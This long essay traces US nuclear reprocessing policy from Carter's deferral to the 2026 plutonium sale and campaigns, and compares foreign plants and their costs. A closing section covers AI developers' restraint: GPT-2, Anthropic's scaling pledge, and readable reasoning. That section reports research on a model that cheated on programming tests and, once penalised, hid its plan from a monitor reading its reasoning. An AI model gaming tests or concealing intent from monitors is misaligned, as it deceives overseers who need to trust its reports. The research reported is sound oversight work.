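On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14302, made it American policy to promote recycling and reprocessing. It gave the Energy Department 240 days to recommend a national policy on spent fuel and ways to use the recovered uranium and plutonium. The recommendations were due in January 2026, but Power Magazine reported in April that the department had not published them.

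In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could combine enrichment, fuel manufacture, reprocessing and waste disposal. Utah offered a corridor of about 300 square miles in Tooele County, west of Salt Lake City, and hoped to begin operations by 2027. In July the department's *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced* (2026) named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts, and West Virginia joined them in September.

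On 1 December the department said it was drafting host agreements with Utah, Tennessee and Oklahoma. Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026) quotes an official in the Idaho governor's office saying that none was final and Idaho was still in talks. Idaho's governor had promised to protect the aquifer beneath the state's likely site from spent fuel. Oklahoma's campus would be privately funded and include a recycling plant and deep boreholes for waste, but KGOU's *Oklahoma among 3 states chosen for nuclear lifecycle campus* (2026) reports that Congress would have to pass legislation first. None of these plans had yet produced a licensed commercial reprocessing plant.

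The plan for weapons plutonium could move faster because the plutonium is already separated. The government had been diluting its surplus and burying it in New Mexico. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to turn the material into fuel. The Department of Energy (2026) offered nearly 20 tonnes, enough for about 2,500 bombs by the IAEA's measure. It chose Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear, and began negotiating with them on 27 May 2026. The companies would pay for the processing plants and would have to submit plans for security and accounting. By early December the department had apparently announced no final agreement.

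According to the New York Times, quoted in nuclear-news' *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (2026), the sale would be the first time the government had made weapons-grade plutonium available to private companies. Defenders of reprocessing in the 1970s could argue that plutonium from power stations makes poor bombs, but that argument does not apply to plutonium from the weapons programme.

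Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, points out that the United States has no operating reactor built to use plutonium fuel. Daniel Speyer, a nuclear engineering professor at New York University, told Kovac he doubted that start-ups could store the material properly. The department promises legally binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. In September an environmental law group, whose clients included Clements's organisation, sent a letter demanding a public environmental review before companies received any of the plutonium (nuclear-news, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026).

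Another of Kovac's interviewees, Scott Roecker of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, recalled that Washington had probably spent billions of dollars removing separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium from countries that did not need them. American diplomats will find that work harder to defend if American companies are using separated plutonium as fuel. The charge of hypocrisy that Carter wanted to remove would return, and it would be stronger than in 1976, when the United States had only planned a plutonium industry.

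### Supporters and opponents of the new policy

Supporters argue that conditions have changed since Barnwell. The Energy Innovation Reform Project, a think tank in Virginia, argues in a report that Power Magazine covered in April 2026 that cost, waste and proliferation no longer rule out commercial recycling. It says recycling would leave less waste to manage and make the country's energy supply more secure. It also points to the American ban on Russian uranium, which has left a gap between supply and demand. The think tank wants a formal presidential endorsement, changes to the law, and federal financing guarantees and service contracts for the first large plants.

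Christina Leggett, one of the report's three writers, directs fuel-cycle technology at Oklo. She is designing the recycling plant Oklo wants to build at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the city where the Clinch River breeder was to be built. Oklo would also receive some of the weapons plutonium, which it calls a "bridge fuel" to get reactors running while the United States expands enrichment. Its European partner newcleo may invest up to $2 billion in fuel plants. Utah, which is competing for a campus, has signed memoranda with Oklo and several other nuclear companies. Much of the optimism about cost comes from people who would sell the product, though their interest does not make the argument wrong.

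The request for guarantees suggests that Leggett and her co-authors do not expect private investors to pay for the first plants on their own. A guarantee would also protect investors if a later president changed the policy again, so the request does not prove that reprocessing is uneconomic.

The main organised opposition to reprocessing comes from the Nuclear Scaling Initiative, a partnership of the Clean Air Task Force, the EFI Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The partnership also wants many more reactors, and aims to help the world add at least 50 gigawatts of nuclear capacity a year by the 2030s. In February 2026 it began a campaign for burying spent fuel intact. Announcing the campaign, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2026) argued that reprocessing is expensive, recovers little that reactors can reuse, creates extra kinds of waste and brings weapons-usable plutonium into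 the fuel cycle. John Deutch, who held senior energy posts under Carter, supported the campaign and added that reprocessing would slow the growth of nuclear power, not speed it up as its supporters promise.

Supporters answer the security objection by pointing to newer processes that never isolate pure plutonium. In pyroprocessing, for example, operators dissolve the fuel in molten salt and use an electric current to collect the plutonium together with other heavy elements. A bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025 would ease licensing for such plants. A Senate committee approved its version that October, but by April 2026 the full Senate had not voted on it.

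Coprocessing at Tokai was supposed to provide the same kind of protection, but American regulators found it weak. The newer mixtures are harder to handle, though a government could still purify them. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the danger there is theft. Purification is a greater concern in other countries, which may ask for whatever process American companies show to be practical.

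### Did the deferral cost the United States its lead?

Rossin makes the broader charge that Carter's policy lost the United States its technological lead in nuclear energy and its influence and credibility with allies. The timing counts against much of this. The United States was already losing reactor exports to European suppliers before the deferral, and Rossin concedes that American utilities had already turned from ordering reactors to cancelling them. The country also had no commercial reprocessing plant in operation, so it had no lead in that industry to lose. The deferral could only have prevented a future industry, and the best guide to what that industry would have been worth is the record of the plants that France, Britain and Japan went on to build.

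Rossin's claim about influence conflates what Carter did at home with what he asked of other countries. The allies were angry mainly about American vetoes, threats to fuel supplies and decisions made without consulting them. The United States could have deferred reprocessing at Barnwell without any of these. Its influence had come from enriched uranium, loans, consent rights and, in South Korea and Taiwan, military protection, none of which required a reprocessing plant. Japan still wanted American consent to its plutonium programme in 1988, and South Korea was still asking for American consent in 2026.

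He is more persuasive when he says that the United States could have reprocessed other countries' fuel, as Britain and France did, to give states in unstable regions less reason to build their own plants. Barnwell had little room for foreign fuel, but a larger American industry could have offered the service to South Korea or Taiwan. The United States would then have had to decide whether to send the plutonium back. It could have given these countries the same help with their waste, at less risk, by taking and storing their spent fuel, but Carter offered to do this only on a small scale.

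The United States did lose practical experience. No American company has run a commercial reprocessing plant since 1972, and Oklo says newcleo would bring relevant fuel experience to their partnership. But the main shortage for American reactor companies is now enriched uranium. John Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, told senators in March 2026 that only Russia and China produced commercial quantities of the more highly enriched fuel that many new designs need. The deferral of reprocessing cannot explain this shortage, because Carter promised in 1977 to expand enrichment. In November Oklo (2026) announced firm contracts to buy such fuel from Centrus, an American enrichment company, with deliveries due to start in 2029.

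## What the reprocessing states built and what it cost, 1980 to 2026

France came closest to building what it had planned. Cogema opened UP3, its La Hague plant for foreign fuel, in 1990 and the enlarged plant for French fuel in 1994. According to Decouple Media's *Nuclear Reprocessing*, the site handled around 1,700 tonnes of spent fuel a year at its peak, slightly more than Cogema had intended. The other large projects fell far short of their plans or never ran.

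| Plant | Plan | Start | Output | Cost | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Hague, France | 1,600 tonnes a year, in the 1980s | 1990 and 1994 | About 1,700 tonnes a year at peak, about 1,000 now | €50–60 billion for the proposed renewal | Running |
| THORP, Britain | 1,200 tonnes a year, about 1987 | 1994 | About 9,300 tonnes in 24 years | £1.8 billion to build | Closed in 2018 |
| Tokai, Japan | 210 tonnes a year, 1977 | 1977 | About 1,140 tonnes in 30 years | $200 million to build, about ¥1 trillion to dismantle | Closed |
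| Rokkasho, Japan | 800 tonnes a year, 1997 | Tests only, 2006–08 | 425 tonnes in tests | About ¥3 trillion to build, against ¥760 billion planned | Unfinished |
| Superphénix, France | 1,200 megawatts, about 1983 | 1986 | About 8 billion kilowatt-hours | 60 billion francs (€9 billion), including dismantling | Closed in the late 1990s |
| Kalkar, West Germany | 300 megawatts, about 1980 | Never | None | DM 7 billion | Amusement park |
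| Monju, Japan | 280 megawatts, late 1980s | 1995 | Ran for about 250 days | More than ¥1 trillion | Closed in 2016 |

THORP reprocessed an average of under 400 tonnes of spent fuel a year, a third of its design capacity. Its worst failure began in 2004, when a pipe broke and dissolved fuel ran onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell. Staff did not notice for about eight months. The liquid contained some 160 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. None of it left the building, but a well-funded plant in a country with long experience had lost track of it.

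The breeders did worse. Superphénix suffered a sodium leak in 1987, and in 1990 snow brought down part of its turbine hall roof. Court cases and licensing disputes kept it idle for years longer. In eleven years it produced about 7 per cent of the electricity it could have made at full power. Its total cost comes to more than €1 per kilowatt-hour produced, many times the price of ordinary power. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, who governed in coalition with the Greens, announced its closure in 1997.

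German engineers finished the Kalkar breeder reactor in 1985, but the state government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to let them load the fuel. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, and a Dutch businessman later bought the site and turned it into an amusement park. Japan's Monju breeder reactor leaked sodium, which caught fire, in 1995, less than four months after it first supplied electricity. The operator restarted it in 2010 but dropped a three-tonne piece of refuelling equipment into the reactor vessel that summer and never ran it again.

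Without breeders, the owners of the plutonium had to store it or, as Oplinger had predicted, burn it as MOX fuel in ordinary reactors. France burned it on a large scale. Britain tried to make MOX for foreign customers at a factory in Sellafield, formerly Windscale. The factory was meant to produce 120 tonnes a year, but it made about 14 tonnes in a decade and closed in 2011.

### How much plutonium is left

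No comparable national figures for civil plutonium exist for 1980. IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies Regarding the Management* records that nine governments began declaring their civil plutonium to the agency each year under guidelines adopted in 1997. For 1980, the amount of fuel each country had reprocessed gives a rough idea of how much plutonium it had separated. Windscale, the largest civil source, had reprocessed roughly 1,000 tonnes of Magnox fuel a year since 1964. At about 2 kilograms of plutonium per tonne, that makes around 30 tonnes, some of which Britain had exported or put into experimental breeders.

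The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, adds up the declarations. The last column below comes from its *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Each figure counts the plutonium inside a country, whoever owns it.

| Tonnes of separated civil plutonium held | About 1980 (rough estimate) | End of 2000 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
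| Britain | 20–30 | 78 | 140.9 |
| France | 5–10 | 83 | 113.7 |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 2–5 | 33 | 66.1 |
| Japan | Under 1 | 5 | 8.6 |
| Germany, Belgium and Switzerland | 1–2 | About 10 | Under 0.1 |
| Total | 30–50 | About 210 | 329 |
| Bombs, at 8 kilograms each | 4,000–6,000 | 26,000 | 41,000 |

The declared world total for 2024 is higher, at about 379 tonnes of plutonium, enough for about 47,000 bombs, because it includes 49.4 tonnes declared by the United States. Most of the US material is thought to be in weapon components, so it has little to do with commercial reprocessing. India does not declare its stocks, and China has not done so since its report for 2016, which listed only 41 kilograms. International inspections cover about 146 of the 379 tonnes. The rest is in states with nuclear weapons, which have promised in various agreements not to use it for military purposes.

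Western Europe and Japan had about 175 tonnes of plutonium in stock in 2000, close to the surplus of 160 tonnes in the middle forecast by Carter's officials. The match was partly accidental, because the plants separated much less plutonium than planned while the breeders consumed hardly any.

The total is still rising. IPFM's *Civilian plutonium declarations for 2023* (2025) gives 374 tonnes for 2023. Most of the increase since then came from France, whose own stock grew by 3 tonnes in 2024, and Russia, whose stock grew by 1.2 tonnes. German utilities, by contrast, stopped sending fuel abroad for reprocessing in 2005 and used the returned plutonium as reactor fuel. By 2024, Germany had reported no separated plutonium on its territory for five consecutive years.

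### When would recycling pay?

Recycling spent fuel saves natural uranium, so it makes more sense as uranium gets more expensive. The break-even price is the uranium price at which recycling costs the same as storing and burying the spent fuel.

Take one kilogram of spent fuel. An owner who recycles it pays to reprocess it (R), to bury the resulting waste (W) and to turn the plutonium into a small amount of MOX fuel. An owner who does not recycle pays to store and bury the spent fuel (S), and must also buy, enrich and manufacture the uranium fuel that the MOX would have replaced. Setting the two costs equal gives:

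**Break-even price = [R + W − S + m × (M − F − E)] ÷ N**

Here m is the amount of MOX made from a kilogram of spent fuel. M is the cost of manufacturing a kilogram of MOX, F is the cost of manufacturing a kilogram of uranium fuel, E is the cost of converting and enriching the uranium for a kilogram of fuel, and N is the natural uranium saved.

Spent fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium and MOX about 8 per cent, so eight kilograms of spent fuel supply the plutonium for one kilogram of MOX, and m, the MOX made per kilogram of spent fuel, is 1/8. A kilogram of ordinary fuel takes about 9.2 kilograms of natural uranium, so the plutonium in each kilogram of spent fuel saves about 1.15 kilograms (9.2 ÷ 8). The uranium left in the spent fuel can save roughly another 0.9 kilograms, though it is awkward to handle.

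Round figures for the costs are $1,000 for reprocessing, $200 for burying the waste, $600 for storing and burying the spent fuel, $1,500 for making MOX, $250 for making uranium fuel and $780 for enrichment and conversion. With these figures, recycling costs an extra (1,000 + 200 − 600) + (1,500 − 250 − 780) ÷ 8, or about $659 per kilogram of spent fuel. Dividing by 1.15 gives a break-even price of about $570 per kilogram of natural uranium. Traders quote uranium by the pound of oxide, and 2.6 pounds contain a kilogram of uranium, so this is about $220 a pound.

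The result depends heavily on the price of reprocessing, and also on the price of enrichment, which has risen sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine. Higher enrichment prices make recycling more competitive because MOX does not need enrichment. The second and third cases below use about $1,900 for enrichment and conversion.

| Case | Plutonium only | Plutonium and recovered uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing at $1,000, older enrichment prices | $220 a pound | $125 |
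| Reprocessing at $1,000, recent enrichment prices | $175 | $95 |
| Reprocessing at $2,000 in a new plant, recent enrichment prices | $510 | $285 |

These figures make recycling look cheaper than it is. They leave out the extra cost of enriching recovered uranium, which contains isotopes that interfere with the process. They also rest on the assumption that used MOX is no harder to bury than other spent fuel, although it gives off more heat and needs more room underground. Most of the inputs are close to those in a 2003 Harvard study by Matthew Bunn, Steve Fetter, Bob van der Zwaan and John Holdren, who had doubted the uranium shortage in the 1970s. General prices have risen by about three-quarters since 2003. The study's break-even uranium price was about $370 a kilogram, or a little over $140 a pound.

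The spot price of uranium peaked at about $43 a pound in 1978 and fell to around $7 by 2000. It jumped to about $136 for a few weeks in 2007, averaged about $30 in 2020, and ranged from about $64 to $107 between the start of 2024 and early 2026. In 1970 dollars, the 2020 price was less than $5, under a tenth of what the Atomic Energy Commission had feared.

Even at the 1978 peak in the uranium price, $43 a pound or about $210 in today's money, reprocessing cost more than the uranium it could replace. Japan's contracts with Cogema and BNFL worked out at about $390 per kilogram of spent fuel, even before the price of reprocessing rose. The roughly two kilograms of natural uranium that each kilogram could replace were worth about $230. The Japanese utilities were therefore paying mainly for somewhere to send their spent fuel, with the plutonium offsetting part of the price.

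The middle row of the table is the most favourable to France. When uranium and enrichment are both expensive, recycling may be close to competitive for an owner whose plant is already paid for. France now has to decide whether to replace its plant, which is a separate question.

### France plans another eighty years

Orano, the state-controlled company that took over Cogema's business, plans a new MOX factory and a new reprocessing plant at La Hague. The government backed studies for both early in 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *France sets out long-term nuclear recycling plans*. A council of ministers and officials confirmed the plans in March 2026 and approved the main principles for financing them, according to Orano's *French nuclear industry stakeholders welcome the outcomes of the fifth Nuclear Policy*. A public debate is due in 2027. Work could begin in 2031, and the facilities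 could open in stages between 2038 and 2050.

The estimates have grown quickly. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, reports that Orano's managing director, Nicolas Maes, told the French Senate to expect €20–30 billion for the reprocessing plant and €5–7 billion for the factory. By October 2026 the figure for the whole project was €50–60 billion, according to Vos Actualités' *60 milliards d'euros* (2026). The later figure also covers three large storage pools, so the two are not quite comparable. Local farmers and residents object to the loss of land and to the demand for water in an area short of it.

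The cost of reprocessing in the new plant will depend heavily on the interest rate. If the plant alone costs €25 billion and handles 1,000 tonnes a year for eighty years, repaying the money at 4 per cent interest above inflation would add about €1,050 to the cost of each kilogram of fuel. Without interest, it would add about €310. Wages, chemicals and maintenance are extra. The $2,000 in the table assumes the higher figure, so a state that lent the money at low interest could lower the break-even price considerably, with taxpayers covering the difference.

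French governments have mostly defended reprocessing as energy security, because France has almost no oil or gas and no longer mines uranium. Orano claims in Power Technology's *France will continue its programme to recycle nuclear materials beyond 2040* that MOX supplies 10 per cent of the country's nuclear electricity. Foreign suppliers cannot cut off that share. The risk to foreign supply is real, since Niger's military government has taken over the uranium mine that Orano ran there. Decouple Media, which otherwise thinks the technology has delivered far less than it promised, says this independence looks more valuable since the Iran war and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

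France could buy the same protection more cheaply by storing uranium. Its reactors need roughly 8,000 tonnes a year. At $100 a pound, €25 billion would buy about fourteen years' supply, although France would have to spread the purchases over a long time to avoid driving up the price. A plant that replaces a tenth of the country's fuel for eighty years saves eight years' supply, or perhaps sixteen if the recovered uranium is used too, and the plant also costs money to run. The recovered uranium offers less independence than it seems to, because France has relied on a Russian plant to convert and re-enrich it.

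French officials appear to accept that recycling alone cannot secure the fuel supply. The council that confirmed the La Hague renewal in March 2025 also told Orano to expand its mining and secure uranium for the next 20 to 30 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *France delays EPR2 reactors to 2038*.

The argument is much stronger if breeder reactors are built. France could then fuel its reactors for centuries with uranium left over from enrichment, and it would need the plutonium to start them. Giscard had this in mind when he compared French uranium to Saudi oil. But France dropped ASTRID, its design for a successor to Superphénix, in 2019, when its atomic energy commission saw no industrial need for such reactors before the second half of the century. A reprocessing plant that opens by 2050 would preserve the option of breeders, but it would mean separating plutonium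 for decades before anyone knows whether it will be wanted.

Waste is the more pressing reason. ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, expects the pools at La Hague to fill up by around 2040 at the present rate. If France stopped reprocessing, it would need somewhere else to put about 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Bruno Le Maire, then finance minister, said the strategy would cut the volume of nuclear waste by 75 per cent, but Decouple Media denies that it meaningfully reduces the volume bound for deep burial. Much of the disagreement is over what to count. The most radioactive waste is set in glass, which takes up less space than the original fuel, but reprocessing also produces contaminated metal and other waste that must go underground. The size of a repository also depends largely on the heat the waste gives off rather than its volume.

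### Britain stops and Japan keeps building

Britain closed THORP when its contracts ran out and finished reprocessing Magnox fuel in 2022. In January 2025 the government decided to immobilise its civil plutonium (IPFM, 2025). Engineers will lock it into a solid, probably a ceramic, for eventual burial, and ministers expect to approve the main building work around the end of the decade. Britain owns 116.8 tonnes, enough for 14,600 bombs. Peter Shore had defended THORP partly as a way to avoid burying plutonium, but Britain now plans to bury it after paying to separate it and store it for decades.

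Another 21.7 tonnes at Sellafield belong to Japan, which owns a total of 44.4 tonnes but keeps only 8.6 tonnes at home. By the end of 2024, the Japanese total had fallen slightly for four years in a row, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. It could fall because Japan was not reprocessing. In 2014, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency had decided to scrap Tokai, the plant Fukuda and Carter had fought over, because the plant could not easily meet the safety rules adopted after the Fukushima accident (The Japan Times (2018)).

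Rokkasho was meant to take over on a much larger scale. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited began building it in 1993 and intended to finish in 1997, according to Reuters' *Japan Nuclear Fuel says reprocessing plant completion delayed due to screening process*. By May 2026 the company had postponed completion 27 times, most recently to March 2027. The governor of Aomori, where the plant stands, said completion would "definitely be delayed" again, while the national government said the deadline stood (Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026)). IPFM's *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) attributes the latest cost increase to new safety rules, the upkeep of an idle plant and inflation. The lifetime cost, including operation and dismantling, now exceeds ¥14 trillion.

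If the plant opens, Japan will have difficulty using the plutonium it separates. IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) shows the plant separating its first 0.6 tonnes in late 2027 or early 2028 and reaching 3.2 tonnes a year, enough for 400 bombs, in the financial year 2030. The MOX factory next door would produce its first fuel only that year. Japanese utilities once hoped to have 16 to 18 reactors burning MOX by 2015. In 2020 they cut the goal to 12 by 2030, according to IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (2023). So far only four reactors have used MOX regularly. Japan promised in 2018 not to let its plutonium stock exceed about 47 tonnes, and the current stock leaves room for less than 3 tonnes more.

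Cost has had little effect on Japanese policy, partly because abandoning Rokkasho would cause an immediate crisis. Aomori prefecture accepted spent fuel from the rest of the country on condition that Japan would reprocess it. If the plant failed, the prefecture could send the fuel back to power stations whose ponds are already filling. In July 2026 the government revised its energy guidelines and set targets for replacing old reactors, but the future of the fuel cycle is still unclear and the waste has no burial site, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

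Japan also has older reasons for reprocessing. Ota (2017), in *Nuclear Security Deficiency*, interviewed Yoshinori Ihara, who drafted Japan's first nuclear plan in 1956 after training at an American laboratory. Ihara recalled that Japan had gone to war partly over access to oil, and that planners wanted all the energy they could get from uranium. A serving official told Ota in 2014 that Japan would never make a nuclear weapon, but that the potential to do so was important in dealing with China and North Korea. This is one anonymous remark, not government policy, but if others in government share that view, the price of uranium will not persuade them to give up reprocessing.

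### Expansion in Russia, China and India

Russia never stopped building breeders. Its 600-megawatt reactor at Beloyarsk has run since 1980, and a larger one beside it has used a full core of MOX fuel since 2022. Russia is also building a new type of fast reactor at Seversk in Siberia and plans a reprocessing plant on the same site.

China has been building two reprocessing plants in Gansu province, each for 200 tonnes a year, and two 600-megawatt breeders on the coast at Xiapu. American defence officials worry that the breeders could make plutonium for China's growing arsenal. This is hard to judge because China has not declared its civilian plutonium holdings for any year after 2016.

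India began building a 500-megawatt breeder at Kalpakkam in 2004 and hoped to finish it in 2010, but engineers didn't start loading fuel until 2024. India has little uranium but a great deal of thorium, which it hopes to use in later reactors started with plutonium from breeders.

All three countries have nuclear weapons, and state bodies pay for their programmes. Engineers at Beloyarsk have shown that a sodium-cooled breeder can run reliably, but not that it can compete on price, since Russia has built only two large ones in more than forty years.

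### Was Carter right, or was he unnecessary?

The United States has run its nuclear industry without recycling plutonium since 1977, as Carter said it could, and the Ford Foundation panel's economic judgement has held up. Most of the allies Carter said had a "special need" to reprocess turned out to need it much less than he or they believed.

A critic can conclude from the same evidence that Carter's policy was pointless. On this view, recycling would have failed anyway, and the United States started a dispute with its allies over plants that would eventually have closed because they were uneconomic. Decouple Media argues that the 1977 decision was aimed at a technology "that market forces had largely sidelined".

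The behaviour of reprocessing customers supports the critic. After the Gorleben plan fell through, West German utilities began building a smaller plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, despite violent protests. In 1989 VEBA, one of the largest utilities, pulled out because reprocessing in France would be cheaper, and the project collapsed. In 1994 Germany changed its law so that utilities could bury spent fuel without reprocessing it, and many stopped seeking new contracts. Swedish, Belgian and Swiss utilities also gave up reprocessing, some by choice and some under political pressure. British Energy, the private company that owned Britain's newer reactors, publicly complained that reprocessing was a waste of its money.

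The timing of the withdrawals from reprocessing also suggests that cost mattered more than the American example. If the American decision had persuaded anyone, some government that was free to reprocess should have dropped its plans in the first few years, before the bills arrived. France, Britain and Japan did not, and local opposition stopped the Gorleben plant. The withdrawals came mainly from the late 1980s onwards, when uranium was cheap and the prices charged by La Hague and THORP were well known. By then American utilities had shown that they could store spent fuel safely in steel and concrete casks. This may have made the choice easier, but utilities elsewhere could have learned the same thing if the American industry had never planned to reprocess.

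But the market constrained reprocessing less than the critic suggests. Utilities that had a choice tended to stop reprocessing, but most of the plants depended on state companies, captive customers and contracts that made customers cover all costs. La Hague is still running, and Rokkasho is still unfinished. Political decisions and accidents did more than costs to end the Superphénix, Kalkar and Monju breeder reactor projects. Where economics did end reprocessing, it took decades, and by 2000 the world had already accumulated enough civil plutonium for some 26,000 bombs. Britain will still be paying to dispose of its share long after the last reprocessing contract ended.

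A finished plant is also much harder to stop than a planned one. By the time THORP was ready in the early 1990s, uranium was cheap and the breeders had no immediate use for its plutonium. The British government let it open anyway, because BNFL had already spent the money and signed the contracts. Barnwell could also have opened if the US government had helped to complete it. Even running at a third of capacity, as THORP did, it would have separated about 5 tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for more than 600 bombs. Reagan's refusal to subsidise the plant might have prevented this even without Carter's deferral, but Ford's advisers had been ready in 1976 to pay for a demonstration there. The deferral's most likely effect on the world's stock of plutonium was therefore in the United States, where it kept Barnwell, a bad investment, from operating.

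## AI developers that held back first, 2019 to 2026

Leading artificial intelligence (AI) developers have several times held something back before their rivals did. In most cases, a company postponed a release or a training run and went ahead later. Carter's deferral was closer to design restraint, which means giving up an available and valuable way of building something because of its danger. AI developers have done this less often, and the closest case concerns whether people can read a model's reasoning.

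In an early and well-known case, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue any text a user gave it, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little because it was not selling GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, made his own version and decided not to publish it. Two researchers from Brown University published theirs in August after using about $50,000 worth of computing. At that price, others could copy the model easily enough that withholding it could delay its spread by only a few months.

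These were the main later cases, as they stood at the start of December 2026:

| Developer | What it held back | How long | Known cost | Who followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Training or releasing models without adequate safeguards | Pledge dropped in February 2026 | Work on safeguards, but no known pause | Eleven companies adopted similar frameworks |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Training a model's written reasoning to look acceptable | Continuing | Unknown | Researchers at rival companies supported the idea |
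| Anthropic, 2026 | Release of its Mythos model | February to June | Part of its lead, by its own account | No clear case |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Training of its most capable models | Two weeks, then 11 days | Delays to research | No clear case |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | A planned product | No clear case |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Some control over what outsiders see and publish | Continuing | Exposure to criticism | OpenAI, in part |
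| Anthropic, November 2026 | Start of its next training run | At least six weeks | Part of its lead, by its own account | Too early to tell |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a detailed framework for catastrophic risks, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy was based on conditional promises. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and it would pause development and release if those safeguards were not ready.

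Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and they did. Anthropic (2026), introducing the policy's third version, recalls that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have now done so. California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks for their own rules. The companies' adoption of these frameworks is the strongest evidence that AI companies follow each other's example, but they copied a policy whose most demanding promise nobody had yet had to keep.

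The promise also had exceptions. Anthropic's first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, and to admit the adjustment publicly.

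On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause pledge. Its main argument was that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

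Anthropic had also found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. With such uncertain evidence, the company had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act. The pledge also gave it a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, since doing so could trigger a pause.

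A company acting alone may have been unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research institute, which had judged in a report that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to be helping by then, but American policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

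The new policy keeps the existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and requires a public report on risk every three to six months. Anthropic promises to try to match any rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The old policy set strict future requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals did not follow, while the new one sets looser requirements that Anthropic will tighten if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

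Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to change its policy if others did not adopt similar commitments, but he concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself. Some felt misled, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered, among other things, how far Anthropic had broken its promises. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to one it would not keep. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible warning, while a report calling the risk unacceptable would carry much less weight if the company released the model anyway. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to stop anything, so nobody knows whether a pause would have persuaded its rivals.

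### Readable reasoning

Since late 2024, leading models have written out their working, which developers call the chain of thought, before they answer. Given a hard programming task, a model may list several approaches, try one, notice an error and start again, mostly in ordinary words. The model reads this text as it writes, so on a long problem the text serves as its working memory. Readers can sometimes see that a model is planning to cheat before it does so.

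Training can stop a model's written reasoning from revealing its misbehaviour. Developers improve reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it read the first model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. It went on cheating but stopped writing the plan down. They advised developers not to put strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, even though some pressure made models behave better at first.

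A developer can also lose readable reasoning by choosing a different design. To produce a word, a model computes a long list of numbers and picks the word from them, which discards most of the information. In December 2024 researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, described a model that fed the numbers back into itself for several steps without writing any words. It scored 97 per cent on a logic test that required planning, against 78 per cent for written reasoning, but only 34 per cent against 43 on school mathematics. The researchers used GPT-2, by then a very small model, so the result is weak evidence of how much a leading developer gives up by keeping its models' reasoning in words. The developer gives up little if the method never works well in full-size models.

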